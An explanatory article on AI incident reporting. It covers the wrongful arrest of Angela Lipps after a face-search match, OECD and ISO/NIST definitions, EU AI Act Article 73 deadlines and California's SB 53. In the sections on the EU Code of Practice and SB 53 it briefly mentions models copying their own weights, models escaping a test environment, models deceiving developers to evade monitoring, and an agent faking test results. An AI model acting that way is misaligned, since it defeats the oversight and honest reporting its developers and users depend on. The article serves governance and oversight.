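# Adverse-impact reporting for deployed AI systems: what counts as an incident and how feedback reaches developers

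## What an adverse-impact report is and who should receive it

An adverse impact is any harm or unfair disadvantage that an AI system causes or helps to cause to people, property, institutions or the environment. Adverse-impact reporting means telling someone who can act on the information that a system in use has had such an impact or come close to it. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have long had similar reporting systems. For AI they are new, and people still disagree about what a report should cover, who has to send it, and where it should go.

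On 14 July 2025 US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a 49-year-old grandmother, at her home in Tennessee, in front of four children she was babysitting. Police in West Fargo, North Dakota, had been looking for someone who defrauded several banks. *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (Janos, 2026) reports that they took the photo from an ID the suspect had used and ran it through Clearview AI, a face-search tool for law enforcement with billions of pictures, which flagged Lipps as a match. She had never been to North Dakota. She spent five months in jail and, by her account, got out after a five-minute conversation with a detective about bank transactions that placed her in Tennessee. The Korea Daily's *AI facial recognition* (2026), on the $10 million lawsuit she has since brought against police, says she spent six months in jail. The interim police chief in neighbouring Fargo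 conceded that "our initial investigation could have been more complete" and said his department now had a formal policy on facial recognition. He also said charges could return if further investigation supported them.

### Who knows what

Lipps is the affected person, meaning someone whom a system's output harms or disadvantages, whether or not they ever used it. The user is whoever ran the search. The deployer, in this case a police department, is the organisation that uses the system in its own work or offers it to customers. The developer, which EU law calls the "provider", is the organisation that built it, in this case Clearview AI. "Operator" means any organisation that builds, supplies or runs a system, and so could have to report. There are also regulators, which have legal powers over some of these parties, and public databases such as the AI Incident Database, which accepts reports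 from anyone and publishes those its editors approve.

Each of them has only part of the information. A person under arrest knows at once that the match is wrong, but may have no idea that software made it. The officer knows about the software but believes the match is correct. The developer may have a record of the search but never hear about the arrest. A useful report would combine this information by including the photograph, the candidates the tool returned, the software version, what anyone did to check the match, and what happened to the person afterward.

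Developers' automated monitoring works well for some failures but not all. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite an analysis of faults in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents, even though one would expect monitoring to work best on faults of this kind. A wrongful arrest may leave no trace on a server, and Sidhu and colleagues point out that detecting harms of that sort depends entirely on the affected people speaking up.

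### Incident, near miss, hazard, flaw, complaint

Legal duties turn on the differences between these words, and people use them loosely.

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system led to harm, such as Lipps's arrest. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The false match would have been a near miss if a detective had looked at her bank records before anyone sought a warrant. A *hazard* is a condition or event that could plausibly lead to an incident, such as a police force making arrests based on a match alone. A *flaw* is a reproducible defect in the system's behaviour, such as a face-search tool regularly returning confident matches from blurred photographs. A researcher could demonstrate and report such a flaw before it hurt anybody.

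The person who makes a *complaint*, by contrast, wants a remedy. *Toward Empowering AI Governance with Redress Mechanisms* uses "redress" for the ways affected people contest a decision, change its outcome or seek compensation, and Lipps's lawsuit is redress in this sense. She could win the full $10 million without any engineer at Clearview AI learning why the tool picked her face. A report can also lead to a repair while the person who sent it gets nothing. But a complaint often contains most of what an incident report would need, so an organisation that treats complaints only as customer service is likely to lose information about its own system.

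The usual starting point for official definitions is the one from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, wrote it after a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. An AI incident, in their definition, is an event, a circumstance or a run of events in which an AI system (or several together), by being developed, used or going wrong, "directly or indirectly" causes at least one of four kinds of harm:

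- (a) injury to people or damage to their health, whether it befalls one person or many;
- (b) disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- (c) violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, workers' rights or intellectual property;
- (d) damage to property, to communities or to the environment.

This definition is broader than it looks. It includes harm caused "indirectly", so an event still counts when a human decision comes between the system's output and the harm. Lipps's arrest therefore qualifies, even though officers chose to act on the match. Psychological harm falls under health, financial loss under property, and damage to a person's reputation under rights. The definition also covers misuse and harm during development, such as Perset and Aranda's example of training on proprietary material in breach of copyright. It sets no minimum severity.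 A separate, higher tier, the "serious AI incident", covers death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, and similar harms, and each jurisdiction may set its own threshold for that tier.

The OECD definition excludes near misses, which Perset and Aranda class as "AI hazards". Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use "hazard" for a condition of the system that becomes dangerous once the system meets the outside world. They count any event that follows from a hazard as an incident, whether it causes harm or narrowly avoids it. The AI Incident Database also accepts "near harm" events. A blocked arrest is therefore an incident for Wei and Heim and for the database, but not for the OECD. Anyone comparing incident totals should first check which definition each total uses.

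Another problem, which no definition has solved, is how to count incidents. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. If two of them came from the same weakness in the same product, a regulator looking for victims would count two incidents, while an engineer looking for causes might well count one. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count such cases among the field's open problems.

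### The choices behind every reporting system

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three senior academics for advice on governing advanced AI. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists what the designer of a reporting system must specify: which events to report, what information to give about them, who must report and who may, and who receives the reports. Wei and Heim, who studied reporting in nine safety-critical US industries, have a longer list that also includes the system's purpose, whether the law requires reports, who learns the reporter's identity, and what the recipient does afterwards. Neither list includes how quickly reports must be made, which is an odd omission because deadlines are among the first things a company's lawyers will look for.

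A reporting system's purpose probably matters most, because it constrains everything else. The system can help others learn from a failure or hold someone accountable for it. Wei and Heim found few systems that do both, since a company will not volunteer its mistakes to an agency that may fine it for them. They suggest building separate systems for the two purposes.

Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge a tension in deciding which events should be reported. They want criteria broad enough to catch harms that nobody foresaw, but they also want to start with a tightly defined set of harms, because trivial reports have overwhelmed reporting systems in other fields. They propose starting small, reviewing the reports that come in, and letting the agency widen the criteria later. This is sensible, but reviewing submitted reports is a poor way to discover the kinds of event that the form excludes.

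They favour requiring developers to report and letting users report too. Wei and Heim would include a wider range of reporters and offer pesticides as a model. Pesticides, like face-search tools, can harm people who never bought them. In the United States, information about that harm therefore comes from farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and hospitals, and most state governments help share it.

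What can be done about a report depends on who receives it. A regulator can compel changes if it has authority over the operator. Bommasani and colleagues would pass reports to whichever existing agency has the relevant powers and expertise, and think that AI-specific powers will not always be necessary. The developer can change the system, but only if it learns of the problem. This is hardest with open-weight models, because anyone can download the trained parameters and run them on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what happens. For this reason, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reporting should cover the whole chain of organisations that put a model to use.

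How fast a report must be filed depends partly on the length of the deadline. Sidhu and colleagues found legal deadlines between 24 hours and 15 days in California and the EU. When the clock starts can matter more. If it had started at the harm itself, a 15-day deadline in the Lipps case would have passed in July 2025, months before her release. If it starts when the operator learns of the error, an operator that doesn't look hard for errors gets more time to report.

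In Wei and Heim's scheme, a report can be open, confidential (the recipient knows who sent it but does not tell others) or anonymous. Anonymity protects the reporter most, but investigators cannot contact an anonymous reporter with questions.

Reports also differ in *what the recipient does* with them. The recipient may share the information with others in the industry, publish it, audit the operator, take enforcement action, or file the report and do nothing more. Reviewing reports properly is expensive. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory cyber incident reports would cost the US cybersecurity agency CISA billions of dollars over ten years. They think the benefits of that reporting are probably far larger, but an agency without such a budget will receive reports that it can't investigate.

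### What management standards ask of companies

A company may also take on reporting obligations voluntarily by following a management standard. The main one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in 2023. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). The standard applies to organisations that use AI as well as those that build it, and an annex lists "controls", or specific measures they should put in place.

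Control A.8.3, "External reporting", is the closest to this subject. It requires the organisation to "provide capabilities for interested parties to report adverse impacts of the AI system". An interested party is anyone who can affect a decision or activity, be affected by it, or perceive themselves to be affected, so Lipps would qualify without being a customer. The accompanying guidance is one sentence long, and its only example of an adverse impact is unfairness. It does not specify who reads the reports, how soon they should answer, or whether a deployer should pass the reports to the developer.

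Employees have a much better-specified reporting channel than outsiders who have been harmed. Control A.3.3 covers a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's own role, which the guidance aims at employees and contractors. The guidance recommends confidentiality or anonymity, qualified staff with powers to investigate, a path to senior management, protection from reprisals and a response within a suitable time.

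Control A.8.4 covers communication in the other direction, and calls for a documented plan for telling users about incidents. The guidance refers the organisation to its contracts and the law for which incidents to report, how quickly, to which authorities and in what detail. A.8.5 adds that the organisation must work out and document what it has to tell interested parties, who may include regulators.

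The guidance on suppliers does give deployers a route to developers. If a deployer finds that a supplier's system has effects that conflict with the deployer's own responsible approach, it should require the supplier to take corrective action. When an organisation finds a "nonconformity", the standard requires it to look for the cause, check whether similar problems exist elsewhere, and review whether its correction worked. The same steps ought to follow an adverse-impact report, but a nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement, and a system can hurt someone while meeting all of its requirements. Organisations also need not use every control in the annex and may design their own, so a certificate does not prove that an affected person has anywhere to send a report.

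The American counterpart is entirely voluntary. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists outcomes for organisations to aim at, and NIST is now revising it. Govern 4.3 calls for practices that enable testing, the identification of incidents and information sharing. NIST's own comparison table matches it with several provisions, including the two ISO controls on external reporting and on communicating incidents. Measure 3.3 more concretely calls for processes that let end users and affected communities "report problems and appeal system outcomes", so incident reports and complaints share one channel, and the organisation is meant to use the results when it evaluates the system. Manage 4.1 includes user input, appeals and incident response in monitoring after release. Manage 4.3 calls for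 the organisation to tell affected communities about incidents and errors, whereas ISO's control mentions only users.

Govern 5.2 covers the last step, in which the team behind a system should regularly build "adjudicated feedback" into its design. "Adjudicated" means that somebody has to decide which reports are right before anything changes, but the framework does not specify who.

### Five views, and what divides them

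Neither standard sets a threshold of harm or a deadline, and there are five main views on how to fill such gaps:

- Operators should have to report serious harm only, because a short list of grave events is clear enough to enforce. EU legislators took this line for high-risk systems, whose providers must report "serious incidents" to national authorities under the rules in the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).
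- Near misses, and failures inside the developer, belong in the reports too, since waiting for the harm is a costly way to learn about the cause.
- Reporting should be voluntary and confidential, as it is in an aviation scheme that NASA runs for the US regulator, because people are franker when a report can't be turned against them.
- Anyone should be able to file a report and read other people's, affected people above all.
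- Reports should go straight to the developer, who can change the system, and preferably while the problem is still a flaw.

Much of the disagreement comes down to three questions of fact: what a given threshold misses, whether operators report what they should, and whether reports lead to repairs. On the second question, Matias and Zhang think that New York's new law on advanced models, the RAISE Act, gives some operators a reason not to report, and Bommasani and colleagues note low compliance even with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions.

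## The case for reporting only serious harm, and the European Union's rules

The best argument for a high reporting threshold starts with the time it takes to handle each report. The EU AI Act's reporting rule, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* reproduces in full, gives a national authority seven days to take appropriate measures after it receives a report. The authority must also notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and if the event concerns fundamental rights, it must inform the public bodies that protect them. An authority can probably do all this for a few dozen grave events a year, but it can't for tens of thousands of small ones. If the small ones arrive through the same channel, staff have to read them all to find the reports of deaths.

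A duty to report every malfunction would produce many reports of minor ones. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives misclassifications and temporary downtime as examples of incidents or malfunctions, and every classifier misclassifies some cases. If a CV-screening tool handled a million applications a year and got one in a hundred wrong, that product alone would generate 10,000 reports a year. The Commission makes a similar argument when it says the focus on serious incidents has "an important filtering function", since authorities would otherwise hear about events that need no action from them.

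A duty to report only a short list of serious harms is also easier to obey and enforce. A hospital knows when a patient has died, but two honest engineers may disagree about whether an error could have killed someone, and a regulator will struggle to fine a company for judging that wrongly. Breaches are also easier to spot. If newspapers cover a death that was never reported to the regulator, anyone can see that a report is missing, whereas nobody outside the company would notice the absence of a report about a near miss.

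The authorities are also new, which makes them poorly suited to receiving reports of every glitch. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, gives the authorities' late creation as one reason for postponing much of the law on high-risk systems.

### The definition, clause by clause

The reporting duty covers only "high-risk" systems, which means AI for certain sensitive uses and AI that performs a safety function in certain regulated products. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification as examples. A general chatbot is not normally high-risk, so if one harms a user, the only reporting duty under the Act is likely to be a separate one for the most capable general-purpose models.

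For high-risk systems, Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of the following:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- (b) serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- (c) a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

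The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendments did not change this wording. The wording closely resembles the OECD's higher tier, the "serious AI incident", except that the OECD requires a violation of rights to be *serious* and the Act does not.

The Act doesn't define "incident". The Commission's draft describes one as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or to reach the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation. These definitions seem to exclude systems that work exactly as their makers built them, but the draft's own examples include one, a lending model that uses postcodes and therefore keeps rejecting applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods. The Commission evidently wants such cases reported, so its examples are a better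 guide than its definitions.

An AI system "directly or indirectly" causes harm if, without the incident, the harm would not have occurred, or probably would not have occurred, in the form it did. As under the OECD definition, this holds even when a person makes a decision between the system's output and the harm. The draft's examples include a doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis because an AI system misread a scan, a lender who refuses a loan because of a wrong credit score, and an employer who considers only applicants who passed the AI's first check.

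The draft then limits causation to uses that fit the system's intended purpose or a "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and excludes incidents due to users' wrong and unexpected use or unexpected errors. If a European police force had used a lawful face-search tool and jailed someone like Angela Lipps, there would have been no arrest without the false match. The provider could still argue that the officers erred by treating a match as proof. The authority could answer that officers trusting a match is highly foreseeable. I think the authority has the better argument, but only because the draft repeats the word "unexpected". A hurried reader could take the passage as a general exemption for human error.

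The draft defines some of the listed harms more precisely than others. Serious harm to health includes life-threatening illness, impaired bodily function, psychological illness that stops someone functioning from day to day, and anything that puts a person in hospital or keeps them there longer. The Commission adapted this list from EU guidance on medical devices, so hospitals at least should recognise it.

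Disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible, which is a very strict test. The draft's signs of irreversibility include having to rebuild physical infrastructure, permanently losing patient or financial records, and contaminating soil or water. This clause would not cover a day-long regional blackout caused by an AI system if engineers restored the power and nothing was broken, though most people would call that a disaster. A death during the blackout could still make it reportable.

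Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use it for its intended purpose, and the damage should also exceed 5% of the purchase price. Under the draft, cultural value and effects on people's livelihoods also matter. For environmental damage, the draft uses criteria from existing EU laws on environmental liability and crime, such as how far the damage extends, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible.

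The fundamental-rights clause is the hardest to interpret. It alone lacks the word "serious", so read literally, it covers any breach of an obligation that protects rights, however small. The European Commission's draft would require a provider to report a breach only if it seriously affects rights in the Charter, the EU's bill of rights, "on a large scale". The draft's examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region or homes in certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds.

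On that reading, neither one wrongful arrest nor one wrongly refused loan is enough, even though the draft uses such a loan to illustrate indirect causation. The Commission added the phrase "on a large scale", which does not appear in Article 3(49), and a court could reject it.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of the definition's vague or undefined terms. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, a scholarly article, asks how anyone could assess uniformly when an incident becomes serious. These criticisms weaken the claim that companies know their duty, but more for some harms than for others. A provider will rarely be unsure whether somebody has died, but it may well be unsure whether its product has breached equality law and on how large a scale. Most cases in hiring, credit and policing depend on that second question.

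### Article 73, step by step

Take a recruitment tool from a Spanish provider. A German employer that uses it discovers that it has been filtering out women.

As the deployer, the employer must immediately tell the provider under Article 26(5), and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The European Commission's draft takes "immediately" to mean within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the provider's duties pass to the employer, adjusted as the situation requires. These duties are demanding for a company that may have no access to the model.

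The provider must report to the authority in the country where the incident occurred, in this case Germany. If it doesn't know where the incident occurred, it must report to the authority in the country where the deployer has its place of business. It has to report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after the incident becomes known.

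Worse events have shorter deadlines. The provider must report a death as soon as it suspects a link to the system, and within 10 days at most. It has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across several member states. The draft adds that a widespread infringement must also qualify as a serious incident. So the provider has 15 days if the tool filters out women only in Germany, but may have only two if it does so in Germany, France and Italy at the same time.

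The text is unclear about whose awareness starts the reporting period. Article 73 refers to the moment when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware, but the Commission's draft mentions only the provider in its section on deadlines. The difference is trivial if the employer tells the provider within a day. If the employer waits a month, the provider's 15 days will have run out before it hears of the incident under Article 73's wording, but will only begin at that point under the draft's. The draft is fairer to the provider, but it also rewards providers whose customers never report incidents to them.

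A first report may be incomplete, as long as a complete one follows. Article 73 sets no date for the complete one.

The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. But until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft's examples include updating software, overwriting training data and modifying log files. This is awkward for a company that updates its product every day, because a repair can also destroy evidence. The provider can still fix the system after informing the authorities.

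### Overlap with older reporting laws

Many high-risk systems operate in sectors that already have incident reporting, and the AI Act mostly leaves reporting in those sectors to the existing rules. If the AI is a medical device or a safety component of one, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and the medical-device rules cover injuries to patients. The same limit applies to listed high-risk uses whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws.

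The draft applies this limit to AI that manages roads, digital networks and supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity, because two other directives already cover those sectors. The directive on the resilience of critical entities requires notice within 24 hours. The cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. Article 73 then covers only discrimination and similar harms. The draft's example is an AI system that decides where to cut power during shortages, uses a proxy for household income, and repeatedly cuts off poor areas.

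The Act has a clause for the disruption of critical infrastructure, yet on the Commission's reading, providers of the AI systems that run such infrastructure never have to report under it. The exemption in Article 73 applies only if the provider itself has an equivalent duty, and a software firm that sells to a grid operator may have none. The draft does not address this gap.

Finance has its own rules for digital incidents, which have the same effect on credit scoring and insurance pricing wherever they apply. By contrast, the breach-notification duty in the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, can apply alongside Article 73 if an AI system leaks personal data. The Commission has promised to explain later how the two fit together. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers of digital products have also had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities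 and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. A single hacked hiring tool could therefore require several reports, each with its own form and deadline.

Manufacturers of toys and lifts that use AI may have to report the same incident twice, once under the AI Act and once under the law for their product. Article 73 does not cover cars, aircraft or ships.

### The most capable general-purpose models

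Article 55(1)(c) places a separate duty on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models, such as those behind the leading chatbots. These providers must track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate.

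Article 55 sets no reporting deadline in days. It also uses the term "serious incident", which the Act defines only for AI systems, although Article 55 covers models. A model is the trained component, and a system is the product built around it. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills both gaps in its ninth commitment on safety and security. Companies sign the Code voluntarily, and following it helps them demonstrate compliance, but Article 55 binds them even if they don't sign.

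| Event | High-risk systems: Article 73 | Most capable models: Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Not on the list of harms | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |
| After the first report | A complete report, with no fixed date | Updates every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution |

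act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the later steps, along with a requirement to keep the records for five years. It also covers the Commission's reporting template for these models, under which filing a report is no admission of wrongdoing. That assurance matters to a company's lawyers, who will otherwise want to argue about every sentence before it goes out.

The entry on cybersecurity departs from the high threshold. It includes the theft of a model's weights, or trained parameters, and a model's copying of its own weights outside its developer's control. Either event is reportable even if it has hurt no one by the time the report is due. The Code therefore already calls for some reports before harm occurs, for the models that worry EU regulators most. The scope of this early reporting is disputed. OpenAI told the AI Office when its models escaped a test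 environment in July 2026, and Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

### What is in force, and what is still a draft

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025. For Article 73 the answer is messier.

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, because the Act sets no separate date for it. The July 2026 amendments postponed three parts of the chapter on high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter, which the amendments did not postpone. Two legal briefings, Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), confirm the general rule that provisions keep their dates unless the amendments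 moved them.

Article 73 probably binds hardly anyone yet, though this is an inference from the text that no authority or court has endorsed. The postponed parts include Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, and Article 26, which contains the deployer's duty to tell the provider. Article 111(2) also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Every CV-screening tool now on sale in the EU fits that description, and it is hard to see how a regulator could enforce Article 73 against such a tool before December 2027.

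The exemption could last far longer than that. According to the European Parliament and Council's explanatory text, it covers a type and model of system, so a provider may keep selling new copies of an old design. A hiring tool that reaches the market in November 2027 and never changes much could stay outside the reporting duty for as long as anyone uses it. Systems for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. Until then, a police force with an older face-search tool might have no duty to tell the provider about a wrongful arrest.

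The guidance is late as well. Article 73 required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026. The Commission's consultation page calls the guidance a draft, and it is best read as one. Parts of it are unfinished, and the example for medical devices is only an ellipsis in brackets. Other parts are out of date. The guidance lists machinery among the products that Article 73 covers, but the amendments have since moved machinery to its own law, which must have matching rules by August 2028.

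### What the threshold misses

The definition requires that harm has happened. If a radiologist notices that the AI has misread a scan and corrects the error in time, the provider has nothing to report under the AI Act, even if the system could make the same error in 200 other hospitals.

Defenders reasonably reply that the Act deals with lesser events in Article 72, which requires providers of high-risk systems to run "post-market monitoring". Providers must collect and review experience from the use of their systems to find out whether anything needs correcting. The misread scan belongs under this monitoring. On this view, the provider should handle the thousands of small errors, because it can fix them, and the authority should handle the few that cause serious harm. Authorities can check whether a provider is monitoring its systems, because the monitoring plan is part of the technical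 documentation, to which they have full access.

This arrangement is weak because each provider sees only its own errors, and an authority must think to ask for them. The amendments also loosened Article 72 somewhat. The Commission can no longer impose a common template for monitoring plans, and must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

The Commission's reading of the fundamental-rights clause creates a different problem, which monitoring doesn't fully solve. To know that a breach has happened "on a large scale", somebody has to count the individual cases. A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, and each employer sees only its own applicants, perhaps too few to tell bias from chance. Only the provider could add up the results across all its customers, and it may not hold data on applicants' ethnicity. The amendments help by letting providers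 and deployers process such sensitive data to detect bias, under strict conditions, but most are not required to do so. A discriminatory system could therefore go unreported because nobody had enough data to see the scale of the breach.

Another criticism is that reports go to many different authorities. A bank's credit model falls under the financial supervisor. Police and border systems fall under a data-protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions. AI in toys or lifts usually falls under the authority that already oversees those products. Since the amendments, the AI Office takes reports on high-risk systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and on AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. Two hiring tools could therefore look identical to an applicant but fall under different authorities. Reports on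 one would go to the AI Office because its maker trained its own general-purpose model, while reports on the other would go to a national authority because its maker uses another company's model.

National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it, so the Commission should end up with a full set of Article 73 reports. Critics who claim that nobody gathers the reports would therefore be overstating the problem. The Commission won't receive reports of injuries from medical AI or failures at power companies this way, because those are reported under other laws. Article 73 doesn't require anyone to combine the sets of reports, look for patterns across them or publish even an annual total. The Act's confidentiality rules cover the information that authorities obtain. The AI Office must publish its decisions on non-compliance,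 with names, but the public may never learn of a report that doesn't lead to such a decision.

Defenders can fairly reply that a report written within two weeks is often wrong, and that publishing it would punish the companies that report promptly. That is a reason not to publish raw reports at once, but it doesn't justify never showing researchers or other providers a corrected summary. Defenders can add that regulators also make their own inquiries. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and that the AI Office presented a review of recent developments, including incidents, to the Act's advisory forum in November 2026.

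Defenders also point out that a high threshold can be lowered later. Article 73 requires the Commission to assess its guidance regularly, so the Commission could drop the words "on a large scale" without new legislation. It could not add near misses through guidance, because the Act itself requires actual harm.

EU law has precedents for a lower threshold. Under NIS2, an incident is significant if it has caused or is capable of causing severe disruption to a service, and the directive on critical entities also covers events with the potential to disrupt. Both directives date from 2022, two years before the AI Act. A ten-person hiring start-up doesn't have a compliance department as power companies do, which is a reason to demand less of it, but many providers of high-risk AI are much bigger.

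## What US state laws require developers to report

California, New York and Illinois exempt small companies from reporting by regulating only developers of "frontier" models, roughly the largest general-purpose ones. There is no equivalent federal law. California acted first, and the other two states copied much of its text. Governor Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and its reporting duty has applied since 1 January 2026.

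### What counts as a critical safety incident

Under SB 53 a developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- (a) unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- (b) harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- (c) loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
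- (d) a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside any evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also be (1) giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, (2) acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, or (3) evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

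The clauses on weights and loss of control therefore apply only if somebody was physically hurt. The injury doesn't have to be serious, so a broken wrist might be enough. The catastrophe clause can apply when nobody is hurt, but then the damage would presumably have to exceed $1 billion. If an unsupervised AI agent destroyed $200 million worth of a company's records, the developer would probably not have to report it.

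Only the deception clause requires no harm, but the model must deceive its *developer*. An agent that fakes test results for a customer doesn't qualify, however often it does so. The exception for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit deception, so a developer might have to report a model that tampered with its monitoring during an ordinary coding test. But the developer also decides whether the behaviour demonstrated a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and if it decides that it didn't, nobody outside the company is likely to find out.

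Many events that worry people fall outside all four clauses. If thieves copied a model's weights without hurting anyone, California would require no report, while signatories of the EU's Code of Practice would have to report the theft within five days. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would probably not count either, because it is a single death and a chatbot that answers badly is not obviously out of control. Angela Lipps's five months in jail involved no reported bodily injury, and a face-search tool is not a general-purpose model.

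### Who must report, and how fast

A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but many of the law's other duties apply only to large ones. The news site CalMatters describes the law as targeting only large developers, which is not true of incident reporting.

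The penalties apply only to large developers. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to report. A smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under it. Companies that build products on other companies' models have no reporting duty, even though they may be the first to see a failure.

The computing threshold may also become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. To account for this, SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of who and what the law covers. The law encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with smaller models.

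A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of "discovering" it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. That authority need not be Cal OES, so Cal OES might not hear about the incident until two weeks later. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident, so it does not create a general duty to warn people of imminent harm from a model.

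### What happens to a report in California

Suppose a developer finds that its model has been hiding actions from the company's monitoring software while working on the company's own code, and decides that the deception clause applies. It files a report through the portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The reporting mechanism only has to cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The Act doesn't require the developer to explain the cause or describe a repair. The developer may, but doesn't have to, amend the report if it learns more.

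Cal OES must review the report and may share it with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. SB 53 does not give the office power to demand the model's logs, interview engineers or order changes. LaRoche criticises all three state laws in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (2026) for requiring reports without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. A developer could file on time and then lose the logs that would explain the event.

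Members of the public can report through the same portal. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. Outsiders would also struggle to explain why an event qualifies, especially under the deception clause, because they are unlikely to see a model deceive its developer.

The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so journalists and researchers cannot use that law to obtain them. The Legislature's stated reason is that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That reason weakens once a vulnerability is fixed, but the exemption has no end date.

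The Act instead requires an annual summary. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Because there are few frontier developers, a detailed account of even two or three incidents could identify the developers involved, so the summary may have to be vague.

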